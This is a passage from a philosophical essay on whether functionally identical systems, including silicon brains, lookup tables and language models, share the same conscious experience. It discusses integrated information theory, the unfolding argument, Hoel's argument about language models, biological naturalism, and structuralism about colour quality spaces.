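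They could say that a world with one kind of basic matter is simpler than a world with two kinds that behave identically. Sebastián insists that we can't ignore worlds like Marta's when discussing panpsychism, just as we can't ignore a world in which the sun fails to rise tomorrow when discussing whether we can know the laws of nature. But a possibility we have to take seriously can still be less likely than its rivals, and simplicity is a common reason to prefer one of two hypotheses that fit the same evidence.

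Sebastián's other argument, which doesn't need zombie particles, starts from the fact that a neuron and a chip that does the same job contain different numbers of particles in very different arrangements. If the inner nature of particles determines how a headache feels, it would be surprising if both always produced exactly the same headache. If a panpsychist replies that the particles determine only that there is some experience, and that organisation determines which one, then there could be a physical duplicate of our world, made of the same kind of particles, in which people had different experiences. Panpsychism was supposed to rule out this kind of possibility. A dualist who believes that separate laws of nature connect organisation with experience doesn't have this problem, because on that view the character of a headache needn't come from the particles.

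## Whether physical causal structure or living tissue also matters

A computer that simulated every neuron in your brain could say everything you say about tomatoes. Many functionalists would expect tomatoes to look the same to it as they do to you. Supporters of integrated information theory would not, because they think experience depends on how the computer's physical parts act on one another, whatever program it runs. Biological naturalists also doubt it, because the computer isn't alive. If either group is right, the same functional description can fit two systems and still leave out something that affects how tomatoes look to them.

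### Experience as a structure of causes and effects

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi based integrated information theory on claims about experience rather than data about brains. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) start from five properties they take every experience to have: it exists for the one who has it, is specific and unified, and has definite limits and a structure. They then ask which physical systems have corresponding causal properties.

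Suppose a system consists of two units, P and Q, each of which copies the other's previous state, and both are on. Because P is on, Q must have been on one step earlier and will be on one step later. P in its present state therefore has a cause and an effect inside the system. The theory counts this as a "distinction", and Q provides another.

To find out how much P does to Q, we compare the system with one in which we have cut the connection. In this simple case the measure is

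φ = p log₂(p/q),

where p is the probability that Q will be on, given that P is on, and q is the same probability after the cut. Here p is 1 and q is ½, so φ is 1. If Q had ignored P all along, the cut would make no difference, p would equal q, and φ would be 0.

A similar test determines whether P and Q form a whole. Suppose Q still copies P, but P now responds only to light from outside. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* gives a device like this, a light detector with an output, as an example of an unconscious system. Q has no influence on P, so cutting the connection from Q to P changes nothing, and the pair's integration is zero. Every network without feedback also fails the test, because its first layer has no causes within the network and its last layer has no effects there. If several overlapping sets of units pass, only the most integrated set is conscious.

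Sets of units can make distinctions too. In a two-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, the pair has a cause and an effect in addition to those of its members. One member's distinction and the pair's both specify the same unit in the same state, and the theory calls this overlap a "relation". The distinctions and relations together make up the system's cause–effect structure. According to the theory, an experience is identical to such a structure. The structure's form is the quality of the experience, and the sum of its φ values, written Φ, is the quantity.

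For example, a system that can specify the states of units a, b and c only one at a time and all together has no way to put them in order. If it can also specify the pairs ab and bc, but not ac, the overlaps place b between a and c. *Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024) uses distinctions and relations in a directed grid of units to explain how time feels. Albantakis and colleagues mention similar work on the feeling of space and the experience of objects, but none on colour, and they don't say which structure is the experience of red.

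Even so, the theory provides an unusually exact criterion of sameness. Kleiner and Tull (2020), in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, describe it as a function 𝔼 that assigns an experience to each system S in a state s. Each experience has an intensity ‖𝔼(S, s)‖, which is its Φ, and dividing by the intensity leaves the quality. Two experiences with non-zero intensity then have the same quality when

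𝔼(S, s)/‖𝔼(S, s)‖ = 𝔼(S′, s′)/‖𝔼(S′, s′)‖.

### Coin counters and simulated brains

Albantakis and colleagues analysed three devices that open a tollbooth gate after eight coins. Each has three units that can be on or off, which gives it eight overall states, and each coin moves it to the next state. All three devices respond to coins in the same way and go through a matching sequence of states. But their units are wired differently, so the theory assigns them different experiences. The table compares them at the same point in the count.

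| Device | Integration of the three units | Cause–effect structure | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | Six distinctions and many relations | 21.01 |
| Second | 2 | Fewer distinctions and relations | 3.64 |
| Third | 0 | Splits into three small structures | Low |

If the theory is true, neither matching behaviour nor a matching sequence of overall states guarantees the same experience. But these devices aren't functional isomorphs at the level of their units, because their units follow different rules. Two devices whose units followed the same rules would have the same cause–effect structure, whether the units were transistors or valves. Swapping the high and low voltages throughout would not change the structure either, so the theory does not support the idea that tomatoes look green to machine D with crossed wires.

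Silent units also matter. In a network of five units, Albantakis and colleagues found 23 distinctions when one unit was off but could still switch on, and only 14 when that unit was disabled, leaving it permanently off. The network's activity at that moment was the same in both cases. Φ was 3.35 with the unit disabled, compared with 22.26 with it on. Chalmers's definition of functional organisation also covers what a system would do in circumstances that never arise.

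The theory conflicts with functionalism more sharply over simulation. A functionalist can treat the memory locations of a brain simulation as its components, as long as they affect one another as the neurons do. Integrated information theorists look at the physical circuits instead. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a computer would probably break down into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran, but that a silicon brain whose parts were physically connected much like neurons would be conscious as we are. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues applied the theory to a simple computer simulating another system and concluded that the two could be functionally equivalent without having the same experience.

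The theory therefore also conflicts with some applications of organisational invariance. A chip that does a neuron's job contains many smaller parts, and these parts might form a more integrated set than the chips do together. The person with a silicon brain would then be an isomorph of you at the level of neurons, but not at the level that matters for experience according to the theory.

### Unfolding a network

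Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Unfolding Argument* that no theory of this kind can be both true and scientific. Their targets include Victor Lamme's view that visual experience requires feedback between brain areas.

1. Scientific tests of consciousness rely on physical measurements that depend on subjects' reports.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a network without feedback that has the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
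3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same inputs and outputs, unless it measures their inner workings.
4. We can't assume in advance that certain inner workings indicate consciousness, because the relation between the two is what we are trying to discover.
5. So a theory that makes feedback essential is false if networks without it can be conscious, and untestable if its supporters insist that they can't.

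The second premise needs a time limit if the match is to be exact. Consider a smoke alarm that keeps sounding once smoke has set it off. It has one unit, which feeds back into itself. Let x(t) be 1 if there is smoke at time t, and let s(t) be 1 if the alarm is on. Starting from s(0) = 0, the rule is

s(t+1) = s(t) or x(t).

To unfold the alarm over three steps, we replace its one unit with a chain of three:

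u₁ = x(0), u₂ = u₁ or x(1), u₃ = u₂ or x(2).

Each unit in the chain works once and passes its result forward, so none affects itself, even indirectly. The table shows what happens if there is smoke only at the second step.

| Step | Smoke | Alarm with feedback | Unfolded chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Off | u₁ off |
| 2 | Yes | On | u₂ on |
| 3 | No | On | u₃ on |

The two devices agree for all eight possible sequences of smoke and clear air. A fourth step would require a fourth unit. If a brain were a network of 10¹¹ simple units that updated every millisecond, unfolding one minute of its activity would take 60,000 copies of the network, or 6 × 10¹⁵ units. No one will build this, but it is tiny compared with Block's table of conversations. (Real neurons don't update in neat steps. *Time consciousness* identifies the assumption of discrete time as the core of the controversy.)

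Doerig and colleagues also describe a less drastic case, in which surgeons replace only the part of a person's brain that processes sound. The implant has no feedback but sends the rest of the brain the same signals as before. The person still says that they enjoy the sound of the rain, even if a theory implies that they no longer hear it.

Their argument about the content of experience bears more directly on phenomenal character. Take a network without feedback that looks at pictures and reports what it sees. Between two of its layers, insert a network with feedback whose structure, according to integrated information theory, is the smell of ham. Then add layers without feedback that exactly undo what the inserted network did to the signal. If fα and fβ are the two halves of the original process and h is the effect of the insertion, the whole now computes

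fβ(h⁻¹(h(fα(x)))) = fβ(fα(x)).

This works as long as h never turns two different signals into one. The outputs are unchanged, so the system still reports seeing a cat. But only the inserted part is integrated, so the theory implies that the system smells ham. We could insert a structure for any other experience in the same way, so on this theory a system's reports need not match the character of its experience at all.

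### How far the argument reaches

Doerig and colleagues exempt functionalist theories from their argument. One of their examples is global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They show that a network without feedback can also make information available in this way, by copying it from layer to layer where other processes can use it. Unfolding the network therefore preserves the function.

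A lookup table, like unfolding, can preserve inputs and outputs. Machine C names colours by looking them up in a table, and a large enough table could match the inputs and outputs of a global workspace for any finite time without making information available to anything. If global workspace theory implies that the table is unconscious, its supporters can't cite any report as evidence. If they decide that the table is conscious, they have replaced the workspace with behaviour as their criterion.

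The same reasoning applies to any functionalism concerned with a system's internal organisation. The argument's premises are just as plausible if "feedback" is replaced with "the functional organisation of a human brain". *When philosophical nuance matters* points out that theories based on causal structure may be compatible with functionalism, since they allow other materials to realise the required structure. The view that Doerig and colleagues defend as "functionalism" is a coarser-grained version of it.

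The four premises together therefore favour behaviourism, but the examples of the perfect pretender and the super-spartans make it hard to accept. This is a reason to look for a faulty premise.

### Replies to the unfolding argument

The fourth premise is a good candidate. Researchers could first test a theory on people, whose reports we have reason to trust, and then apply it to systems whose reports we don't know how to interpret. Astronomers similarly learn what stars are made of by comparing starlight with the light of heated elements on Earth. Doerig and colleagues accept that an approximate measure of integration is high in people who are awake and low in people in a coma or dreamless sleep. They attribute this to efficiency, because a brain without feedback would usually need far more neurons and would not fit in a skull. If so, integration could accompany consciousness in humans without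 being identical to it.

This explanation shows that the human data are ambiguous, but functionalists can't use them to settle the question either. Human brains have both feedback and the functions it supports, so we can't tell from a correlation with consciousness which of the two matters.

Supporters of integrated information theory can also point out that they derived it from what each of us knows about our own experience, not from experiments on reports. In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply that this makes the problem worse. If experience has no connection with anything measurable, reports about first-person experience are untrustworthy. Since the theory's starting points depend on such reports, accepting the theory would mean rejecting its foundations.

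This reply goes too far. In a human brain, the structure that the theory identifies with experience also helps to cause reports, and it still does so even if an unfolded network could produce the same reports differently. Block gave Shoemaker a similar answer about pain and the nation of China. The ham case is more awkward, because the experience makes no difference to what the system reports about it. But a theory can allow such cases without implying that our own experience is like that.

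Other critics question whether the two networks match. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* objects that unfolded systems can't repair themselves and tend to diverge from the originals when someone intervenes on them. For example, the smoke alarm will never sound again if we destroy its only unit, but if we destroy the second unit of the chain, the third can still detect smoke at the third step. Doerig and colleagues treat brain stimulation as a further input, which an unfolded network could also match. That is reasonable for a pulse from an electrode, but less so for damage, since the chain has no single part corresponding to the alarm's unit. We could use this difference to tell which device we have, but not to tell which of them, if either, is conscious.

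### A dilemma for theories of consciousness

Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel generalised the argument in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020). Hoel explains in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) that a test compares two functions. Given an observation o, pred(o) is the experience that a theory predicts from a system's inner workings, and inf(o) is the experience that an experimenter infers from the system's reports or behaviour. If the two differ, the mismatch counts against the theory.

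If the system is replaced with another that has the same outputs, and the theory's prediction changes but the experimenter's inference doesn't, the theory fails for the new system. Replacing A with C would refute a theory that ties the look of red to subtracting one signal from another. If a theory's predictions depend only on outputs, they can never conflict with the experimenter's inference, so no test could refute the theory. Hoel calls such theories trivial.

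Hoel argues that the same dilemma arises for programs. Every computable input–output function has a shortest program that computes it. A theory that makes different predictions about a given program and the shortest one fails when we swap them. If the theory always makes the same predictions about both, then only the function matters, not the details of the program.

The dilemma relies on the experimenter making the same inference after the swap. But we don't judge a groan the same way once we learn that it came from a tape recorder. If we discover that a colour report came from a lookup table, we may reasonably withdraw our inference, which would remove its conflict with the theory that denied the table an experience. Hoel considers restricting the inferences to humans, but he objects that we could then learn nothing from non-human behaviour. A less drastic restriction would let a system's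 history and mechanism affect how much its behaviour counts. This gives up on a test that is neutral among all theories, but there may be no such test.

### Hoel's argument about language models

Hoel applies the dilemma to language models that no longer change after training. His argument has five main steps.

1. A lookup table has nothing on which a theory could base a prediction of consciousness except its inputs and outputs, so any theory that calls it conscious is trivial.
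2. A chain of exchanges leads from a language model to a simple network with one hidden layer, and from there to a table, while the outputs stay the same or very nearly so.
3. A theory based on something that changes along the chain fails when we make the exchange.
4. A theory based only on what stays the same is trivial.
5. So no testable, non-trivial theory implies that the language model is conscious.

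Hoel concludes that these models are not conscious, assuming that there is a true theory that is testable and non-trivial. Someone who thinks that some facts about experience may be untestable will reject this assumption. The third step is also odd, because the exchange refutes a theory only if the table's outputs are evidence that the table is conscious, and Hoel has already concluded that it isn't. A theory on which the model is conscious and the table is not would then seem to be right about the table.

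Two bloggers raise other objections. jacktlab, in *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, argues that the disproof assumes that illusionism is false, and that so is the form of dualism on which a non-physical mind affects the body. julianrdcosta, in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, objects that no civilisation could build the table. For a model that chooses among 100,000 word-pieces and reads 1,000 of them at a time, the table would need 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries. In reply to a similar worry, Hoel says that the steps for building the table are at least well defined. As with Block's machine, whether it could be built matters mainly if the claim is about what could happen under the actual laws of nature.

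Hoel thinks humans escape the dilemma because they never stop learning. A fixed table always gives the same output for the same input, whereas a person who hears a joke twice reacts differently the second time. A table's input could include the whole history, as a language model's does when it processes the whole conversation again before each reply, but Hoel says the table's input would then differ in kind from the person's. A theory based on learning is also not trivial, because people can learn something without showing it in their behaviour.

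But by this standard, the smoke alarm isn't fixed either. It responds differently to clear air depending on whether there has been smoke, and the chain that replaces it needs that history as input. Hoel's definition therefore seems to protect anything with a memory, including many of the feedback networks that Doerig and colleagues meant to unfold. He regards continual learning as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, so the alarm need not be conscious. However, he would need a narrower definition to show that learning, rather than simple memory, makes the difference.

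### Two biological claims

Biological naturalists reject both the functionalist's description and the circuit diagram of integrated information theory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* defines their view as the claim that consciousness needs an organic, living substrate, and notes that it comes in many versions. These versions often run together two claims about a silicon brain:

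- Required material: even if silicon could have exactly the functional organisation of a brain, it would have no experience, or a different one.
- Unrepeatable organisation: silicon can't have the functional organisation of a brain, at the grain that matters.

We can tell which claim someone is making by asking what a perfect silicon isomorph would experience. Someone who thinks living material is required will say that it would not experience what we do. If they think only that the organisation is unrepeatable, they can say that it would have our experiences but that nobody could ever make one, which is compatible with organisational invariance.

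### Whether the material must be alive

John Searle compared consciousness with digestion. A computer model of a stomach doesn't digest pizza, and he saw no more reason to expect a computer model of a brain to feel pain. He thought something not made of carbon could be conscious if it had the brain's power to cause consciousness, but he denied that running the right program is enough to give a machine that power.

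Functionalists answer that simulating some processes also carries them out. A simulated calculator, for example, adds. Searle's comparison therefore supports his view only if we already have reason to think that experience is more like digestion than like addition.

Williams (2024) similarly argues in *Grounded Computation & Consciousness* that a computation is a description that many physical systems can fit, and that a description of an experience has no feel of its own. This is true, but functionalists attribute the experience to a physical system, not to the description, and claim that the system has it because of the causal relations the description picks out. Williams's argument from evidence is better. A friend who jumps at a loud noise resembles you in both behaviour and physical make-up, from molecules to organs. An octopus shares much of our chemistry but has a differently organised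 nervous system, so its experiences may well differ in character from ours. A machine-learning model shares neither our chemistry nor our anatomy.

In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), Block distinguishes the computational role of a process from the biological mechanism that realises it. Neurons signal by moving charged particles across membranes and releasing chemicals, and a chip could perform the same computation without doing either. Block argues that theorists have neglected the possibility that such mechanisms are necessary for consciousness. He also points out that sophisticated machines look like better candidates for consciousness than simple animals if we give priority to roles, but worse candidates if we give priority to biological mechanisms.

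A functionalist can reply that every animal we believe to be conscious has both neurons and a complex organisation, so Block needs to say which mechanism matters and why a substitute that did the same job would fail. Without an answer, the appeal to biology shows only how little we know, and our ignorance counts against the functionalist too.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth's more specific reason to connect consciousness with life is that experience is rooted in the brain's predictions about the body, which help keep the organism alive. On this view, a hungry animal's feelings are part of the regulation it needs to survive, whereas a computer's continued existence does not depend on its states in this way.

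Functionalists can accept much of this. Regulating a body is something a system does, so they can include it in the functional role of hunger and ask whether a robot could do it too. If the robot had to find energy, repair its parts and avoid damage, it would have needs of its own in at least one ordinary sense. Seth could answer that a living cell also continually produces the material it is made of. Functionalists will then ask why that should affect how hunger feels, or how a tomato looks, if all the signals stay the same.

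The claim that experience requires a particular material also faces the problem that Doerig and colleagues raised, because no report could show that a perfect silicon isomorph lacked experience. A biological naturalist could reject the fourth premise, as other critics do, and look in living people for a biological property that tracks experience better than any functional property does. Finding one would give us some reason to doubt the isomorph's reports.

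### Whether other materials could do the same job

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao question whether such an isomorph could exist. Godfrey-Smith emphasises that brain activity includes more than signals sent from cell to cell. Large groups of neurons also have electrical rhythms, and the fields these create may affect other neurons. These patterns depend on the membranes, ions and chemistry of living cells. A computer could simulate them, but its own physical activity would be quite different.

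Cao argues that the more we include in a neuron's functional role, the fewer materials can fill it. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) explains her point by contrasting two kinds of function. If a function divides into simple, independent jobs, we can replace each part with anything that does its job. A complex, integrated function places many more constraints on its parts, including fine-grained ones. For instance, a neuron responds to temperature, oxygen and drifting chemicals as well as to signals at its synapses, so a replacement that responded correctly to all of these might have to be a neuron.

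This creates a difficulty for functionalists who rely on a finer-grained description. A description with enough detail to exclude the tape recorder with artificial skin could be made detailed enough to exclude everything except living brains. Functional organisation could then still be the right criterion, but it would no longer allow for experience in many materials, and allowing for that was a large part of its original appeal.

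Functionalists can answer that many of these details may not matter. The temperature and chemistry of your brain vary during the day, yet the tomato doesn't seem to change colour when they do. If small variations don't affect how the tomato looks, a silicon brain would not have to copy the brain's temperature and chemistry exactly. It might need to match only the features that change experience when altered, and we don't yet know which those are. Where a diffusing chemical does matter, engineers could in principle build a chip that releases it.

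Engineering could gradually resolve this dispute, but not the claim that living material is required. Each time an artificial part took over one of a neuron's jobs, the organisation would look more repeatable, while each failure would support Cao and Godfrey-Smith. Even many failures would not show that a perfect isomorph, if one existed, would lack our experiences.

### The water machine and the table

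As originally described, machine A passes signals in one direction, from its receptors to its words, so according to integrated information theory, neither A nor machine B, its counterpart with pipes and valves, has a unified experience. To apply the theory to the perceivers the machines stand for, we must suppose that A has the feedback of a human brain and that B copies that feedback. For the biological views, we must also suppose that A is alive. The table shows whether B and C would then share A's experience of the tomato.

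| View | B, with pipes and valves | C, with a lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | Yes, if its physical parts act on one another as A's do at the grain that counts | No, because its physical causal structure is different |
| Living material is required | No, because it isn't alive | No, because it isn't alive |
| The organisation is unrepeatable | It would, but no such machine is possible | No, if A's organisation is necessary for the experience |
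| Inputs and outputs are enough | Yes | Yes |

Building C from living cells would remove the objection that it isn't alive, but C would still look up its answers. Biological naturalists who think being alive is necessary but not sufficient for experience would then have to say what else the cells must do.

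## Position in a space of similarities

The red of a tomato looks more like the orange of a carrot than like the blue of the sky. According to structuralism about experience, such similarities and differences determine, wholly or in part, how the tomato looks. If they determine it wholly, the tomato looks the same to two people when their experiences of it have the same position in the pattern of similarities and differences among all the experiences each can have. This would be so even if one of them had no neurons or living tissue, or if the two were wired differently.

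### From judgements to distances

Psychologists build a quality space by collecting judgements of similarity, turning them into distances, and looking for an arrangement of points that fits them. Suppose Ann looks at pairs of coloured patches and rates how different the two patches in each pair look, from 0 for no difference to 10. The ratings below are invented.

| | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
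| Red | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Yellow | – | 5 | 7 |
| Green | – | – | 5 |

Red, yellow and green can't lie on a line with yellow in the middle, because red and green would then be 10 units apart and Ann rated them only 7 apart. They form a triangle instead. Blue goes on the opposite side from yellow, 5 units from both red and green, which makes a square with sides of 5. The diagonals of this square are about 7.07, so the arrangement is very slightly wrong for two of the six pairs. (On the earlier circle of four hues, distance ran round the edge instead of straight across, so opposite hues were twice as far apart as neighbours.)

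With dozens of colours, a computer does the fitting by a method called multidimensional scaling. If dᵢⱼ is the rated difference between colours i and j, and xᵢ and xⱼ are their positions, the computer moves the points to make the sum of

(dᵢⱼ − |xᵢ − xⱼ|)²

over all pairs as small as it can. For Ann's square the sum is about 0.01.

The ratings also determine how many dimensions the space needs. If Ann had rated every pair 5, no flat arrangement would fit, and the colours would have to sit at the corners of a pyramid with a triangular base. Some sets of ratings fit no arrangement exactly. If she had rated yellow and blue 9 apart and left everything else the same, the computer could find only a compromise, however many dimensions it used. (The squares of the two diagonals of a four-sided figure never add up to more than the squares of its sides. Here 7² + 9² is 130, but 4 × 5² is only 100.)

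Hues form a ring, although the wavelengths of light lie along a line from about 400 to 700 nanometres. Purple closes the ring because it looks like both red and blue. The space therefore describes how colours look to people, which we couldn't work out from the light alone.

Experimenters can collect similarity judgements in several ways. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (Paßler and Doerig, 2024) describes tasks in which people choose whether purple or orange looks more like blue. Another method measures the smallest differences people can detect, but *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* (Kob, 2023) reports the objection that perception may make finer distinctions than conscious experience does. Similarity ratings seem closer to experience, but they change with context and aren't always symmetrical. Someone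 might judge pink to be more like red than red is like pink, whereas the distance between two points is the same in both directions.

An experimenter's assumptions can also shape the result. In 1916, Hans Henning arranged smells in a prism with six primary odours at its corners. He chose the six partly from descriptions that he and two collaborators made on a walk through a botanical garden. Critics later pointed out that he had too few subjects and no proper statistics, and that assuming six primaries biased his analysis of the smells in between. Researchers still disagree about how many dimensions smell has, so it is not yet clear what it would mean for two people's experiences of coffee to have the same place in a space of smells.

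### Description, constraint and full structuralism

Almost everyone accepts that quality spaces are useful descriptions of how experiences compare. Their usefulness doesn't show that an experience's position in the space makes it what it is, just as the usefulness of a table of travel times between towns doesn't show that the times make each town what it is.

Some researchers also use the spaces to constrain theories of the brain. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* objects that experiments comparing seeing with not seeing leave out what an experience is like. Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021) propose in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness* that the neural basis of a type of experience must share the structure of that type. Their example is an experiment in which Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger measured people's brain activity as they looked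 at different colours. In an area of the visual cortex called V4, the patterns of activity formed a ring like the colour circle. The researchers could also identify the colours from activity in V1, an earlier area, but the patterns there were arranged differently. The proposed constraint therefore makes V4, but not V1, a candidate for the basis of colour experience.

Full structuralism is the claim that an experience's relations to other experiences completely determine its character. Only this claim makes position in a quality space a constitutive criterion of sameness. The philosophers Austen Clark and David Rosenthal make this claim about sensory qualities, which they define by their positions in a quality space. Rosenthal also holds that a state can have such a quality without anyone being aware of it, so in his view position in the space determines which quality a state has but not whether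 the state is conscious.

Lyre's *Neurophenomenal structuralism* also treats particular experiences as strictly relational. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* most directly states the view that an experience of a shade of red is what it is because of how much it differs from experiences of every other shade. Fink and his co-authors also identify types of experience by their relations, so they combine full structuralism with the constraint on theories.

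Kob distinguishes the claim that relations can pick out each colour from the stronger claim that they make it the colour it is. Kob is sympathetic to the stronger claim but thinks that someone searching the brain for the structure of colour experience has to assume only the weaker one. This seems right, since a detective can identify a man by his place in a family tree without believing that this place makes him who he is.

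### What the Yoneda lemma proves

Tsuchiya and Saigo (2021), in *A relational approach to consciousness*, are harder to classify. They propose to characterise each experience by all its relations to other experiences, and describe this approach as neutral about what ultimately exists. But they also suggest that the essence of colour experience lies in the relations among colours, which is full structuralism about colour. They defend their approach with the Yoneda lemma, a theorem from category theory.

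A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Arrows that meet end to end combine into a single arrow, and every object has an arrow to itself. For example, the objects could be experiences of grey patches, with an arrow from one to another if the first looks at least as bright as the second. The Yoneda lemma implies that two objects in a category are equivalent if and only if their arrows to all the objects match in a systematic way. The proof is short when there is at most one arrow from any object to another, as in this example.

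1. Suppose that A looks at least as bright as exactly those patches that B looks at least as bright as.
2. A looks at least as bright as itself, so B looks at least as bright as A.
3. B looks at least as bright as itself, so A looks at least as bright as B.
4. So A and B look equally bright.

Distances work the same way. If A and B are equally far from every experience, then B is as far from A as A is from itself, so the distance between them is zero.

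Tsuchiya and Saigo apply the idea to a well-known picture of a chessboard partly in shadow. Two of its squares, A and B, are printed in the same grey, but B looks much lighter. According to the theorem, two squares that look different must differ in their relations. A and B do, because B looks nearly the same as one of its neighbours and A doesn't. When the researchers painted the neighbouring squares white, A and B looked the same to Saigo. Tsuchiya could still tell them apart, though they looked much more alike than before.

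In this example the arrows mean "nearly indistinguishable", and such arrows don't always combine, because a row of patches can lead from red to orange in steps that nobody notices. Tsuchiya and Saigo suggest dealing with this by giving the arrows degrees of similarity. They also admit that the theorem is never surprising when there is at most one arrow between objects. They expect it to be more useful when there are many, and when direct comparison is difficult, for example between colours at the centre and the edge of vision.

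The lemma can't show that full structuralism is true. Two things are equivalent in a category if they are the same in the respects that its arrows record. In the category of sets, five letters are equivalent to five numbers, because the arrows record only how members of one set pair with members of another. Topologists treat a coffee cup and a doughnut as equivalent because their arrows leave out differences in shape that stretching can remove. If the arrows between experiences leave out part of how red looks, two experiences can be equivalent in the category and still look different. To exclude this possibility, we would have to show that the arrows leave nothing out, which is what full structuralists and their opponents disagree about.

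The lemma also requires us to compare A's and B's relations to the same objects. This is possible within Ann's experience, because she can compare her experiences at the centre and the edge of vision with the same further experiences. But the lemma, like Shoemaker's functional definition of similarity, doesn't apply across people. To compare Ann with Ben, we have to match one whole set of experiences with another, and the lemma doesn't determine which matching is correct.

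Tsuchiya and Saigo discuss an objection about an unfamiliar creature called Karl. If Karl finds one shape more like a second than a third, we learn something about how three of his experiences compare, but not whether they are experiences of reds, greens or smells. Tsuchiya and Saigo reply that a few comparisons are not enough, but the complete collection of relations would determine the answer. In support, they point out that there are no reports of patients who lost only red through brain damage. In the cases they know of, patients lose all colour in part of the visual field, whereas people often forget a single word.

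This evidence suggests that colours depend on one another in the brain, but a more ordinary explanation is that some colours share a channel. In the simple model of colour vision described earlier, a single channel carries both red and green, so damage to it would affect both, whether or not the colours' relations to one another make them what they are.

### Colours that could change places

Swapping red and green on the evenly spaced circle of four hues preserves every distance. This is a problem for a full structuralist even within one person's experience. Suppose two experiences have the same character whenever a matching that preserves all distances takes one to the other. The swap is such a matching of Ann's colours to themselves, and it takes her red to her green, so red and green would look the same to her, although she sees them as opposites.

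A structuralist can avoid this result by comparing whole ranges of colour before individual colours. Any single matching of Ann's colours with Ben's pairs her red and her green with two different colours of his, so her red and green remain distinct. Similarly, −1 has two square roots, i and −i, and swapping them throughout algebra leaves every true statement true, but they are still two different numbers.

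On this reply, Ann's and Ben's colours can be alike as wholes, but if two matchings fit equally well, the criterion does not determine whether the tomato looks the same to both of them. A full structuralist will say there is nothing more to know, but anyone who began by asking about the tomato may think this abandons the question.

Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, calls an aspect of experience "non-collatable" if we have no reasonable way to identify it across several people. The relations between such aspects can still be collatable. For example, Ann can tell Ben that orange looks closer to red than to blue even if she can't tell him how any of the three looks. Kleiner's definition concerns what we can identify, so it allows for facts we can't find out.

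Human colour experience is irregular, so this problem may not arise for real people. Full structuralists can either deny that creatures with symmetrical colour experience are possible, as Hilbert and Kalderon do, or accept that some questions about the individual colours these creatures experience have no answer.

### Newman's objection

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for Bertrand Russell's view that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. Any collection of things has any structure you like, provided that it has enough members. If we pair each of four teacups with one of Ann's colours, and define the distance between two cups as the distance between their colours, the cups have the structure of Ann's colour experience, wherever they physically are.

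More generally, if m pairs each colour with a different thing, we can define a distance D between the things by

D(m(p), m(q)) = d(p, q).

So structural similarity is, as Kob says, "cheap to have". If we claim only that some relation among Ann's brain states has the structure of her colours, we claim little more than that her brain has at least four states.

He replies that researchers look for a specific relation. They compare the similarity of experiences with the similarity of patterns of neural activity, and those patterns may or may not form a ring. V1 and V4 gave different results, so the claim isn't trivial. Researchers still have to choose how to measure the similarity of two patterns, and Kob acknowledges that there are many ways. Choosing a measure before looking at the results would prevent them from picking one because it produces a ring. Lyre looks for an answer in the spatial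 and temporal relations among events in the brain, which an observer can't redefine at will.

This answers Newman's objection to the search for neural structures. It helps full structuralists less, because the relation that matters in experience is how alike two colours look. If they have to mention that relation, they explain the look of individual colours by something that is itself a matter of how things look, so they have not explained character by structure alone. This would still be an achievement, since one relation would replace thousands of separate qualities, but it would leave something about experience unexplained.

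### Whether relations need something to relate

Crimson seems to resemble vermilion because of how each of them looks, just as one brother is taller than another because of the height each has. If so, the qualities explain the distances between them, and full structuralists are wrong to explain the qualities by the distances.

Some philosophers of physics answer that relations are more basic than the things they relate, a view called ontic structural realism. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, identify this view with a strong reading of Tsuchiya's approach. The view is consistent, but many people find it hard to understand how a relation of similarity could exist before there is anything to be similar.

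A less radical answer is that brain states occupy the places in the space, as pieces of wood occupy roles in chess. A bishop is a bishop because of how it moves in relation to the other pieces, and it can be made of ivory or plastic. Something always plays the role, but no hidden bishop-quality explains why it moves diagonally. If colours are like this, the relations between them hold between brain states, which needn't have a colour quality of their own. The critic will say that we experience colours from the inside and that red doesn't seem like a mere role.

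Loorits (2014), in *Structural qualia*, proposes that an experience of red has a complicated internal structure that fully determines its quality and that we can identify with a pattern in the brain. On his account, the experience seems simple because the brain misperceives this structure, just as a chord can sound like a single thing to someone who can't pick out its notes. The similarities between colours then have a basis in the experiences themselves, because an experience of crimson can resemble one of vermilion by having a similar internal structure.

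But appealing to internal structure also changes the criterion for when two experiences are alike. Two people's experiences of a tomato would now match because the experiences have the same internal structure, which would also determine their places among other colour experiences. A critic can still ask what the parts of that structure are like in themselves, apart from their relations. Loorits treats them as parts of a neural pattern that science can describe in purely structural terms. This answer won't satisfy panpsychists, who think that matter also has an inner nature.

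### Structures that the brain uses

Two kinds of experience might have the same structure yet feel completely different. Paßler and Doerig compare colour, which varies from red to green and from blue to yellow, with emotion, which varies from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited. In a simplified model, both form a plane with two pairs of opposites. If position in this plane alone determined how an experience feels, red might feel the same as pleasure.

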